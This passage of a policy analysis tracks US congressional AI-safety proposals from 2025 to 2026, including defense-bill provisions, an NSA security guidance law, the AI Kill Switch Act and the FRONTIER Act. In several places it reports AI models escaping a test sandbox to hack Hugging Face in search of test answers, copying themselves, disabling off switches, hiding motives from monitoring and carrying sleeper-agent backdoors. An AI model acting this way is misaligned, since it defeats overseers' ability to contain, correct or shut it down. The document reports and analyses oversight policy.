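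The strategy is also easier to weaken. It covers "advanced or general purpose" AI, which includes ordinary chatbots, so the department could write most of it about tools that its staff already use. The first task is a partial safeguard because it covers only systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the law does not specify whether "existing" means existing in December 2025 or when the committee writes its policy.

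The law is more specific than Rounds's bill about human control. The guardrails must keep "appropriate human decision making" in the use of AI "to the extent practical", and the committee must assess people's ability to override an AI system by technical or other means. That assessment is the closest either provision comes to addressing loss of control. However, the law does not require the department to build the ability to override into any system, and it does not mention that a system might resist.

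### Whether the committee has met

Both texts set the same dates. The secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027. The law adds a requirement that the committee meet at least once every three months.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of June 30, 2026, that the department had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. No announcement appears to have followed by December. The law does not require the department to announce either event, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed the deadline.

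Even a committee that met on schedule might do little. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it could meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members have other demanding jobs. They may send subordinates, who could write an adequate report and leave difficult disagreements for later. But similar committees have pushed the department to act on software and autonomous systems. The committee will also exist for 11 months after the report, giving it time to put its recommendations into practice if Congress kept asking about them.

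On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. He also suggested six areas for the committee to study (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

The department's priorities may be a bigger obstacle than the schedule. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that systems do not behave as people intend. The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows AI down. Kraus concluded that the department might carry out the law's safety provisions less cautiously than their wording suggests. Staffing is another problem. The office that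 has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

A neighboring provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a team to write a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models the military already uses. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, so a very powerful model used by only a small group of planners would not qualify.

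### Why stolen weights matter

The second proposal aimed to keep advanced models out of foreign hands. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts and fix faults it discovers later. If someone steals the model's weights, the company can do none of this for the stolen copy, and the thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

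Copying a model is also much faster than training one. If a model has 1 trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. Training such a model could take months on one of the world's largest computing clusters.

Theft could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, its developer might decide not to release it, but a thief could use it anyway. A thief might also run the model without the monitoring that its developer relied on, making loss of control more likely. If China could steal each American model soon after training, the United States would lose its lead, and American developers would have more reason to hurry. At the House China committee's June hearing, Mark Beall had wanted the United States to use that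 lead to move carefully.

Sabotage is a separate danger. An intruder who could alter a model or its training data might plant a hidden behavior, like the "sleeper agent" that Jack Clark described at the same hearing, and leave the developer with a model it could no longer trust.

### The playbook

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) in the House on June 11, 2025, two weeks before he and Raja Krishnamoorthi took part in the China committee's hearing. The original cosponsors were Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. LaHood chaired the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and Gottheimer was its senior Democrat.

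The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) directed the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook". The center would identify weaknesses at data centers and developers, work out which information would help a thief most, and suggest ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. To do this, it would have to interview experts, visit AI facilities and review companies' safety frameworks.

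The bill covered AI with abilities that would pose "a grave national security threat" if someone stole it. Its examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-improvement. Autonomy and self-improvement are also relevant to loss of control, but the bill presented them only as reasons to prevent theft.

Under its most unusual clauses, the NSA would have to say whether any level of security would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government facility. The sponsors added that the first clause did not authorize any regulation.

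Two more versions appeared in November. The House Intelligence Committee included most of the playbook in section 411 of its annual bill, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), on November 19. News reports still called it a playbook, but the bill's term was "guidance." The Senate version dropped the study of a government project and added coverage of sabotage and the AI supply chain, which includes training data and computing systems.

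The negotiators released the final text less than three weeks later. The table compares the four versions, ending with U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

| | H.R. 3919 (June) | House intelligence bill (November) | Young-Kelly bill (November) | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Playbook | Playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
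| **Danger** | Theft | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| **Attackers** | Nation-states and other well-resourced groups | Same | Same, if foreign | Nation-states only |
| **Protecting model weights** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| **Study of a government AI project** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Reports to Congress** | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 days and one year | After 180 and 365 days | None |
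| **Public version** | Required | Required | Required | Up to the NSA |

### What section 6601 kept and lost

The law kept the central requirement that the NSA identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, find the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and recommend defenses. It also kept the Senate's addition of sabotage. A new clause, absent from all three earlier bills, lets the NSA work with companies and researchers on "model safety and security" and offer them computing resources.

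The version that became law lost most of the detail. It dropped the list of dangerous abilities, so the NSA could concentrate on ordinary business software instead of the models whose theft would be most harmful. It does not mention model weights or employee vetting, though the NSA can cover both. It also leaves out criminal groups, though a gang that stole a model could help terrorists. No version covers a model that copies its own weights out of a company, but strict limits on what can leave a company's network would make this harder, just as they would make spying harder.

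The law requires the NSA to publish guidance but sets no deadline, and this omission may matter most. "Publish" can also mean sharing the guidance with selected recipients in classified form. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the negotiators' notes on the act, gives detailed directions on section 6602, about spy agencies' use of AI, but none specifically on section 6601. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the NSA is behind schedule.

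The NSA could have written such guidance without a new law. In May 2025, its AI Security Center joined the FBI and other agencies in issuing advice on securing the data behind AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. Section 6601 made part of this work a legal duty. The original bill would also have required a study of what it would take to secure the most dangerous models, with a deadline for delivering it to Congress.

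### Concern about AI, or about China?

Section 6601 is mainly about competition. In *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025), all four House sponsors talked about foreign adversaries or the AI race, and none mentioned loss of control. "It's simple: the U.S. must win the AI race," Moolenaar said. Krishnamoorthi, who announced his AGI Safety Act two weeks later, spoke of "the balance of global power". Young also stressed America's technology advantages in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly).

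The sponsors' main example also had little to do with catastrophe. They said there was evidence that DeepSeek had illegally used distillation to copy insights from American AI. Such copying would hurt American companies, but it does not require stealing weights. H.R. 3919 would probably have covered it, because its definition of theft included "exploitation of public interfaces", a phrase that Section 6601 does not contain.

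The sponsors' motive matters less if the guidance works, because good security makes theft harder whatever they feared. But a sponsor who cares only about China has no reason to object when an American company with excellent security runs a dangerous model carelessly.

Section 1535 is better evidence of concern about AI itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented it as preparation for "tomorrow's AI risks", and the enacted text supports that description more than Rounds's original did. It covers whether people could override American systems, which a bill concerned only with beating China would not need to address. But a general may want an override simply because unreliable weapons lose battles. Two of the committee's six tasks are also entirely about adversaries, and three others concern how the department should use AI.

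The two concerns can overlap closely, as they do in Banks's letter. He presented the committee as a tool for competing with China, but he also asked whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that they would improve very rapidly. Beall had described this in June as the point where the danger starts. Banks wanted to know whether it could give one country a lasting lead, not whether people could control the result. He also asked how the United States could detect secret AI development in China. A government would need to know this to check that China was keeping an agreement on superintelligence, though Banks did not propose such an agreement.

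The law also bars the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's models, with some exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It requires security standards for military AI as well. Kraus saw the law as an attempt to promote innovation and safety while reducing dependence on China. That description is fair to the law as a whole, but members will learn little from section 1535 or section 6601 about the safety of a particular commercial model.

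Neither provision requires an AI developer to test its models. A company can ignore the NSA's guidance, and it doesn't have to give the steering committee any information. Section 1513 comes closest to placing a duty on developers, because it will impose security standards on companies that supply AI to the Defense Department. Those standards concern theft and tampering, and a company can avoid them by not taking military contracts. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have applied to every developer of a sufficiently large model, regardless of its customers.

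In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, revived some of the lost ideas in an amendment he filed to the next defense bill. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Defense Department. It restores a definition of AGI, the protection of model weights and the study of a secure government project. It also adds exercises on AGI crises and would have the department consider "strategic deception" by AI systems. The amendment may not get a vote. It would not require developers to test their models either.

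## Why some proposals advanced and others stalled

Two of the 2025 proposals on advanced AI became law, but both lost much of their detail before passage. The table compares them with the year's other main proposals. It also includes the failed moratorium on state AI laws and the GUARD Act, a bill on children and chatbots from the two senators who wrote the testing bill. Cosponsor counts exclude the lead sponsor and come from different dates, so small differences mean little.

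| Proposal | Who has the duty | Mandatory? | Main risk named | Lead sponsors | Cosponsors | Committee | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** (S. 2938) | Developers of the largest models | Yes | Loss of control, scheming, weapons | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 2 | Senate Commerce | No hearing or markup |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Employers | Yes | Specific dangers to the public; theft of AI | Grassley (R), Coons (D); Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | 6 in the Senate, 7 in the House | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | No markup; sponsors also filed it as a defense amendment |
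| **AGI Safety Act** | Developers of AGI | Yes, as announced | AGI that does not share human values | Krishnamoorthi (D) | None | None | No sign of introduction |
| **AGI steering committee** (S. 2604) | Defense Department | Yes | Military effects of AGI; adversaries' progress | Rounds (R) | 1 | Senate Armed Services | Law, as section 1535 |
| **AI security playbook** (H.R. 3919) | National Security Agency | Yes | Theft of models | LaHood (R), Krishnamoorthi (D) | 3 at introduction | House Intelligence | Law, as section 6601, with no deadline |
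| **Moratorium on state AI laws** | States | A condition of federal money | Conflicting state rules | Cruz (R) | Part of a budget bill | Senate Commerce | Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| **GUARD Act** (S. 3062) | Chatbot companies | Yes | Harm to children | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 11 by December 2025 | Senate Judiciary | Committee approved it, 22–0; not law |

### Binding only the government

The two measures that became law put duties only on the government, and both passed as part of the annual defense bill. Their sponsors also linked them to competition with China. Any of these three features could explain their success, so we need to compare other cases to tell which ones mattered.

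Developers had little reason to fight either measure, because neither would burden them. But Congress does sometimes impose duties on technology companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective tracker of AI bills from August 2026. Ted Cruz, the main opponent of approval requirements for AI, sponsored the act in the Senate, so he did not oppose every rule for technology companies.

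Bills that apply only to the government can also stall. The bill to establish CAISI in law would not require any developer to submit a model, yet members were still trying to pass it two years after a Senate committee approved it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls it a "longstanding bipartisan measure" and reports that House members had put its text into a larger draft.

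### Competition with China

Competition with China is a weaker explanation. It fits the security playbook bill well, since all four House sponsors presented it as a way to stay ahead of foreign rivals. But the GAIN AI Act, on exports of advanced chips, had the same appeal and failed. The Senate included a version in its 2025 defense bill, which negotiators dropped after lobbying by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The moratorium on state laws also failed, although its supporters cited the race with China.

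Talking about China probably helped the measures on theft and military planning but hurt the testing bill. A Republican who might not vote for regulation can support protecting American models from Chinese spies, but may oppose mandatory testing because it could slow down American companies competing with China.

### Joining a bill that must pass

Of the three explanations, inclusion in the defense bill best accounts for why some proposals advanced. Neither Rounds's bill nor the House playbook bill passed on its own, and Congress might never have found time for them as separate bills.

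Getting a measure into a must-pass bill and keeping it there is still difficult. The moratorium was dropped from the budget bill, and its supporters then failed to get preemption into the defense bill. The defense bill's drafters usually consult the leaders of other committees before including measures in those committees' jurisdiction. Rounds's committee and the playbook concerned the Pentagon and the NSA, which the armed services and intelligence committees already oversee, but a testing program for commercial models would probably have needed Cruz's consent.

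The two successful proposals most plausibly advanced for two reasons. They were in the defense bill, so they did not have to compete for separate time in Congress, and they put duties only on the government, so no company or committee chair had a strong reason to object. The GAIN AI Act, which was in the Senate's defense bill, faced a powerful opponent, and the CAISI bill had few obvious opponents but no place in the defense bill. This explanation rests on only two successes, though, and the negotiators made many of their choices in private.

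### The same sponsors, a different bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, a month after their testing bill. Comparing the two bills is useful because the sponsors' popularity, party and skill are the same for both.

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. It would require companies to verify users' ages and chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A company could face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with a minor or encouraged a minor to self-harm.

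The chatbot bill attracted support quickly. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, lists seven Democrats and four Republicans who had signed on by December 10. They included Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. Blumenthal was then still the testing bill's only cosponsor.

On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0. Hawley said it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates also objected to language they considered overly broad.

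The comparison rules out some explanations for the testing bill's failure. Republican senators were willing to work with Blumenthal and to regulate AI companies, even with criminal penalties and over the industry's objections. Blumenthal argued for the GUARD Act on the grounds that the country could no longer accept "trust us" from technology companies, and that argument applies equally well to frontier models.

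One important difference is which committee received each bill. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary, which received the GUARD Act, but neither sits on Commerce, which received the testing bill. But Commerce has also backed some rules for AI companies. In August 2026, it unanimously approved a package of children's online safety bills (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The package would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to add privacy safeguards for children and "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots.

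The most likely remaining reason for the difference is the subject of the bills. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the Judiciary Committee vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Senators could support the GUARD Act because of what had already happened to those families, whereas supporting the testing bill meant acting on a forecast, and a senator who voted no would not have to face anyone hurt by a rogue AI system. Children's groups had also spent years lobbying Congress about social media, so senators already knew the arguments.

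Even this support did not make the GUARD Act law. The House passed its own children's package in June 2026, but Birnbaum reported that senators of both parties considered it inadequate because it did not require companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm. Despite a unanimous committee vote, senators in mid-November still hoped to pass online safety measures through the must-pass defense bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

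Hawley also backed the AI LEAD Act, which Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced on the same day as the testing bill. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. A developer might take more care if it expected to pay for a disaster, but people could sue only after the harm had happened. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where both senators sat, and had not become law by December 2026.

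### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' warnings

The testing bill may have stalled in 2025 because loss of control still seemed hypothetical. Events in 2026 provide a rough test of this.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped their restricted test environment, reached the open internet and broke into live systems at Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said two of its most advanced models were involved.

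This time the victim was a real company, whereas the company and executive in the blackmail test that Jack Clark had described to the House China committee a year earlier were fictional. The incident showed that a model could cause harm outside the company that developed it during a test of its abilities, though it was not a catastrophe. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office.

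In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about existential risks. IAPP reported that OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same week, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. Sixteen months earlier, Sam Altman had told Cruz that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

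Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill and did not get one. Other members wrote new proposals, several of which went further. The bill should have moved by now if the main obstacles had been the lack of a real incident and opposition from developers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in gave the bill publicity, and the sponsors cited it as a reason for the bill, but the posted draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the break-in.

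The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that make such a system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security could update both definitions by rule, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve a change in the threshold.

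The bill would work as follows:

1. **Preparation.** A company must be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down.
2. **Reporting.** It must tell the department about a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
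3. **Orders.** If the secretary finds that an incident has occurred, the department may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
4. **Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

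A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this bill would let the government turn off a dangerous model, but it would not require anyone to look for the danger in advance. The two bills could complement each other, with the Energy Department testing models and Homeland Security acting on incidents.

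The definition of loss of control is narrower than Hawley and Blumenthal's. It requires a model to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so a chatbot that answers in the wrong language would probably not count. It also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which might rule out the sponsors' own example, the Hugging Face break-in, because it began during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the evaluation. The sponsors could fix this by covering any test that affects an outsider's systems.

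Semafor questioned whether a company could shut down every copy of a model, since models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Someone must also notice the problem before using the switch. Lieu acknowledged that the bill would not cover models with published weights, which anyone can run on their own computers.

Another objection is that the government already has enough power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu replied that this proved the need for the bill, since officials had to improvise with a trade law that left them no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down. His reply is a strong argument for clear procedures, but a weaker one for the claim that the government could not act at all.

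Mark Beall, who had testified about superintelligence in 2025, endorsed the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

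The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, but the two are separate texts, though some coverage treats them as one bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft, with two more members from each party. They did not formally introduce it. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a revised version of only the parts on the Commerce Department's work.

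The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The plans would have had to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model would get around human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also included whistleblower protections, Roll Call reported.

In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but the federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Technology companies praised this part and consumer groups criticized it, according to Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called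 it a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. But if those rules did not cover a new danger, states would have to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to end.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks revising it. They narrowed the preemption and strengthened the rules on audits and incident reports, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The requirements depend on a developer's size, and coverage depends on its spending on AI research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan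 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill had five original cosponsors.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought passing it would still be a "heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also praised it, although his think tank had attacked the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's Energy Department testing program that April. Both proposals would let outsiders examine frontier developers, but the FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors instead of giving the government model weights. That suggests some critics of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill objected to its method more than to mandatory oversight.

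If developers choose and pay private auditors, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose customers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes private audits, wanted clearer auditing rules and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

### The Senate talks

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on their own bill. It had the best prospects in the Senate because Thune controlled the floor and Cruz controlled the committee. IAPP cited people familiar with the talks who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the senators' motivation.

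Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers, meaning a legal obligation to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would not be able to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

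The power to block a release would go well beyond the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It would be close to the prior approval Cruz criticized in May 2025, except that companies might be free to sell a model unless the government objected. Cruz's willingness to discuss this power is significant, but he publicly described the proposed bill as dealing with "biological or nuclear threats" and did not mention loss of control. The proposed bill would also give him some of the preemption he failed to win in 2025.

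The negotiators wanted different things. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would test their models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were in trouble over how far the bill should go. By September 29 they had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

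Two Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also tried to force a vote, but the attempt did not produce a law. Senators in the minority have few ways to force a vote. They can ask for unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks the request, and most other routes need votes from the majority.

The break-in and the warnings had brought more powerful members into the negotiations and made stronger measures acceptable to discuss, but obstacles remained. When Rozen wrote, the House planned to meet for only one more week before the election and the Senate for three. Trump was opposed, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Preemption divided even people who wanted federal safety rules.

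### After the November elections

Many of the people behind the 2026 proposals had worked on earlier ones. Lieu and Obernolte had sponsored the House whistleblower bill, and Klobuchar and Schatz had cosponsored the Senate version. Moran had asked Beall about a red line for AI at the June 2025 hearing. Trahan and Kennedy had not led any of the main 2025 proposals.

None of the new measures had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were still in the House, and there is no sign that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had introduced an agreed bill. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members were already preparing for the next Congress. Moran was starting a House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

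On January 3, 2027, Democrats will take control of both chambers, and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair. Cantwell is next in line for it and supports mandatory federal testing, so a new version of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could at least get a hearing. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature.

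## How many members of Congress shared the concern

By January 2026, about 20 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly shown concern about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. By September, after a summer of incidents and warnings from AI companies' employees, dozens were calling for urgent action. These counts cover only public statements and actions. No published survey appears to have asked members in confidence whether they fear losing control of AI, so estimates of what the rest believed depend on indirect evidence.

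### What each kind of evidence measures

Leading a bill takes staff time and some political capital, so it is good evidence that a member cares about the subject. Cosponsoring is weaker evidence, and not cosponsoring is even weaker evidence that a member doesn't care.

Congress held no recorded vote in 2025 on any bill that was mainly about loss of control. Ninety-nine senators voted to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, but the vote did not record their reasons, and the Federal Bar Association noted that they might have had 99 different ones.

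Public statements are the most common evidence, but whether members make them depends on the occasion. At the House China committee's hearing in June 2025, members asked about loss of control partly because two witnesses had just described it. A member who never attends such a hearing may have an opinion but no reason to state it.

Reports of private views come mostly from campaigners. Nate Soares of MIRI, who has spoken to elected officials since mid-2023, writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that frank talk about superintelligence gets a far better reception than talk about safer subjects such as deepfakes. ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but does not say how many agreed. It reports that more than 110 lawmakers in Britain have recognized superintelligence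 as a national security threat, which is better evidence than a count of meetings because a politician can attend a meeting without being persuaded.

### A study of every member's statements

On January 16, 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong called zroe1 published *What Washington Says About AGI*, which tried to establish where every member of Congress stood. The work cost about $300 and had three steps:

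1. **Research.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and collected quotations and notes.
2. **Scoring.** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave each member three scores: for how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human survival, and how much they focused on competition with China.
3. **Comparison.** zroe1 plotted the scores against ratings of members' ideology from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

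The scoring instructions were meant to separate fear of AI from fear of China. To score high on survival, a member had to see AI as a risk to humanity and not just to the United States. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not treat China as relevant to AI, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one.

Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress, and zroe1 left them out of the charts. Few of the rest took AGI seriously, and those who did ranged from progressive to conservative. More than half of the members most worried about human survival were Democrats. China was a prominent topic in both parties, but the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to talk only about China.

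The study says "roughly 20" members take AGI seriously, and its published list has 21 names. The table sorts them by the study's own descriptions.

| Concern about safety | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Sanders, Blumenthal, Foster, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | Hawley, Nathaniel Moran |
| **Partial or uncertain** | Murphy | Rounds, Crenshaw |
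| **Little or none; mainly the race with China** | Slotkin | Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts |

The list includes 11 Democrats and independents and 10 Republicans. Ten of the Democrats and independents voice some concern about safety, compared with four of the Republicans. If party made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The 14 members who voice some concern make up less than 3 percent of Congress.

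Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, is an example of the bottom row. She said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She accepts that AGI could be enormously powerful, so she wants the United States to build it first.

Three of the members most worried about safety have some technical background. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. The study's heading for this section is "Those who know the technology fear it". Three people are too few to show that, and the causation could run the other way, with worry about AI leading politicians to study it.

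### How far to trust the count

GPT-4o could have given the same member a different score on another run, so the study averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a member with a 70 percent probability of scoring 90 and a 30 percent probability of scoring 30 would get 72. Averaging reduces chance variation but does not correct errors the model makes consistently on a certain kind of statement. zroe1 spot-checked the scores, checked every quotation in the post, and found at least one small error in the wider data.

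Checking has probably removed most false entries from the list, so omissions are the bigger problem. The list includes three of the four members who raised loss of control at the June 2025 hearing, but omits Neal Dunn, the Florida Republican who asked about the blackmail test. It also omits Jerry Moran, Jack Reed, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, who sponsored the Romney bill on extreme risks in 2024. The bill covered weapons and cyberattacks, so they may not belong on a list about AGI, but they had clearly shown concern about catastrophe. Adding these five to the 14 already listed gives 19 members.

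Cosponsor counts can also be a poor guide to how many members are concerned. Five of the 14 concerned members on the list are senators: Sanders, Blumenthal, Murphy, Rounds and Hawley. By June 2026, Sanders, Murphy and Rounds had not cosponsored Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and its other cosponsor, Marsha Blackburn, is not on the list.

Public statements can also overstate a member's willingness to act. One reader who works in politics warned in a comment on the study that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to object to.

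The study also reflects only one point in time. Eli Crane, who asked in April 2026 whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction", is not on the January list. Claude may have missed earlier remarks by Crane, or he may not have made any.

### Other counts of members and staff

A second classification of members appears to reach the opposite conclusion about party. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* used bills and public statements to classify 256 members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. (Its party totals add up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent critical, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 percent positive.

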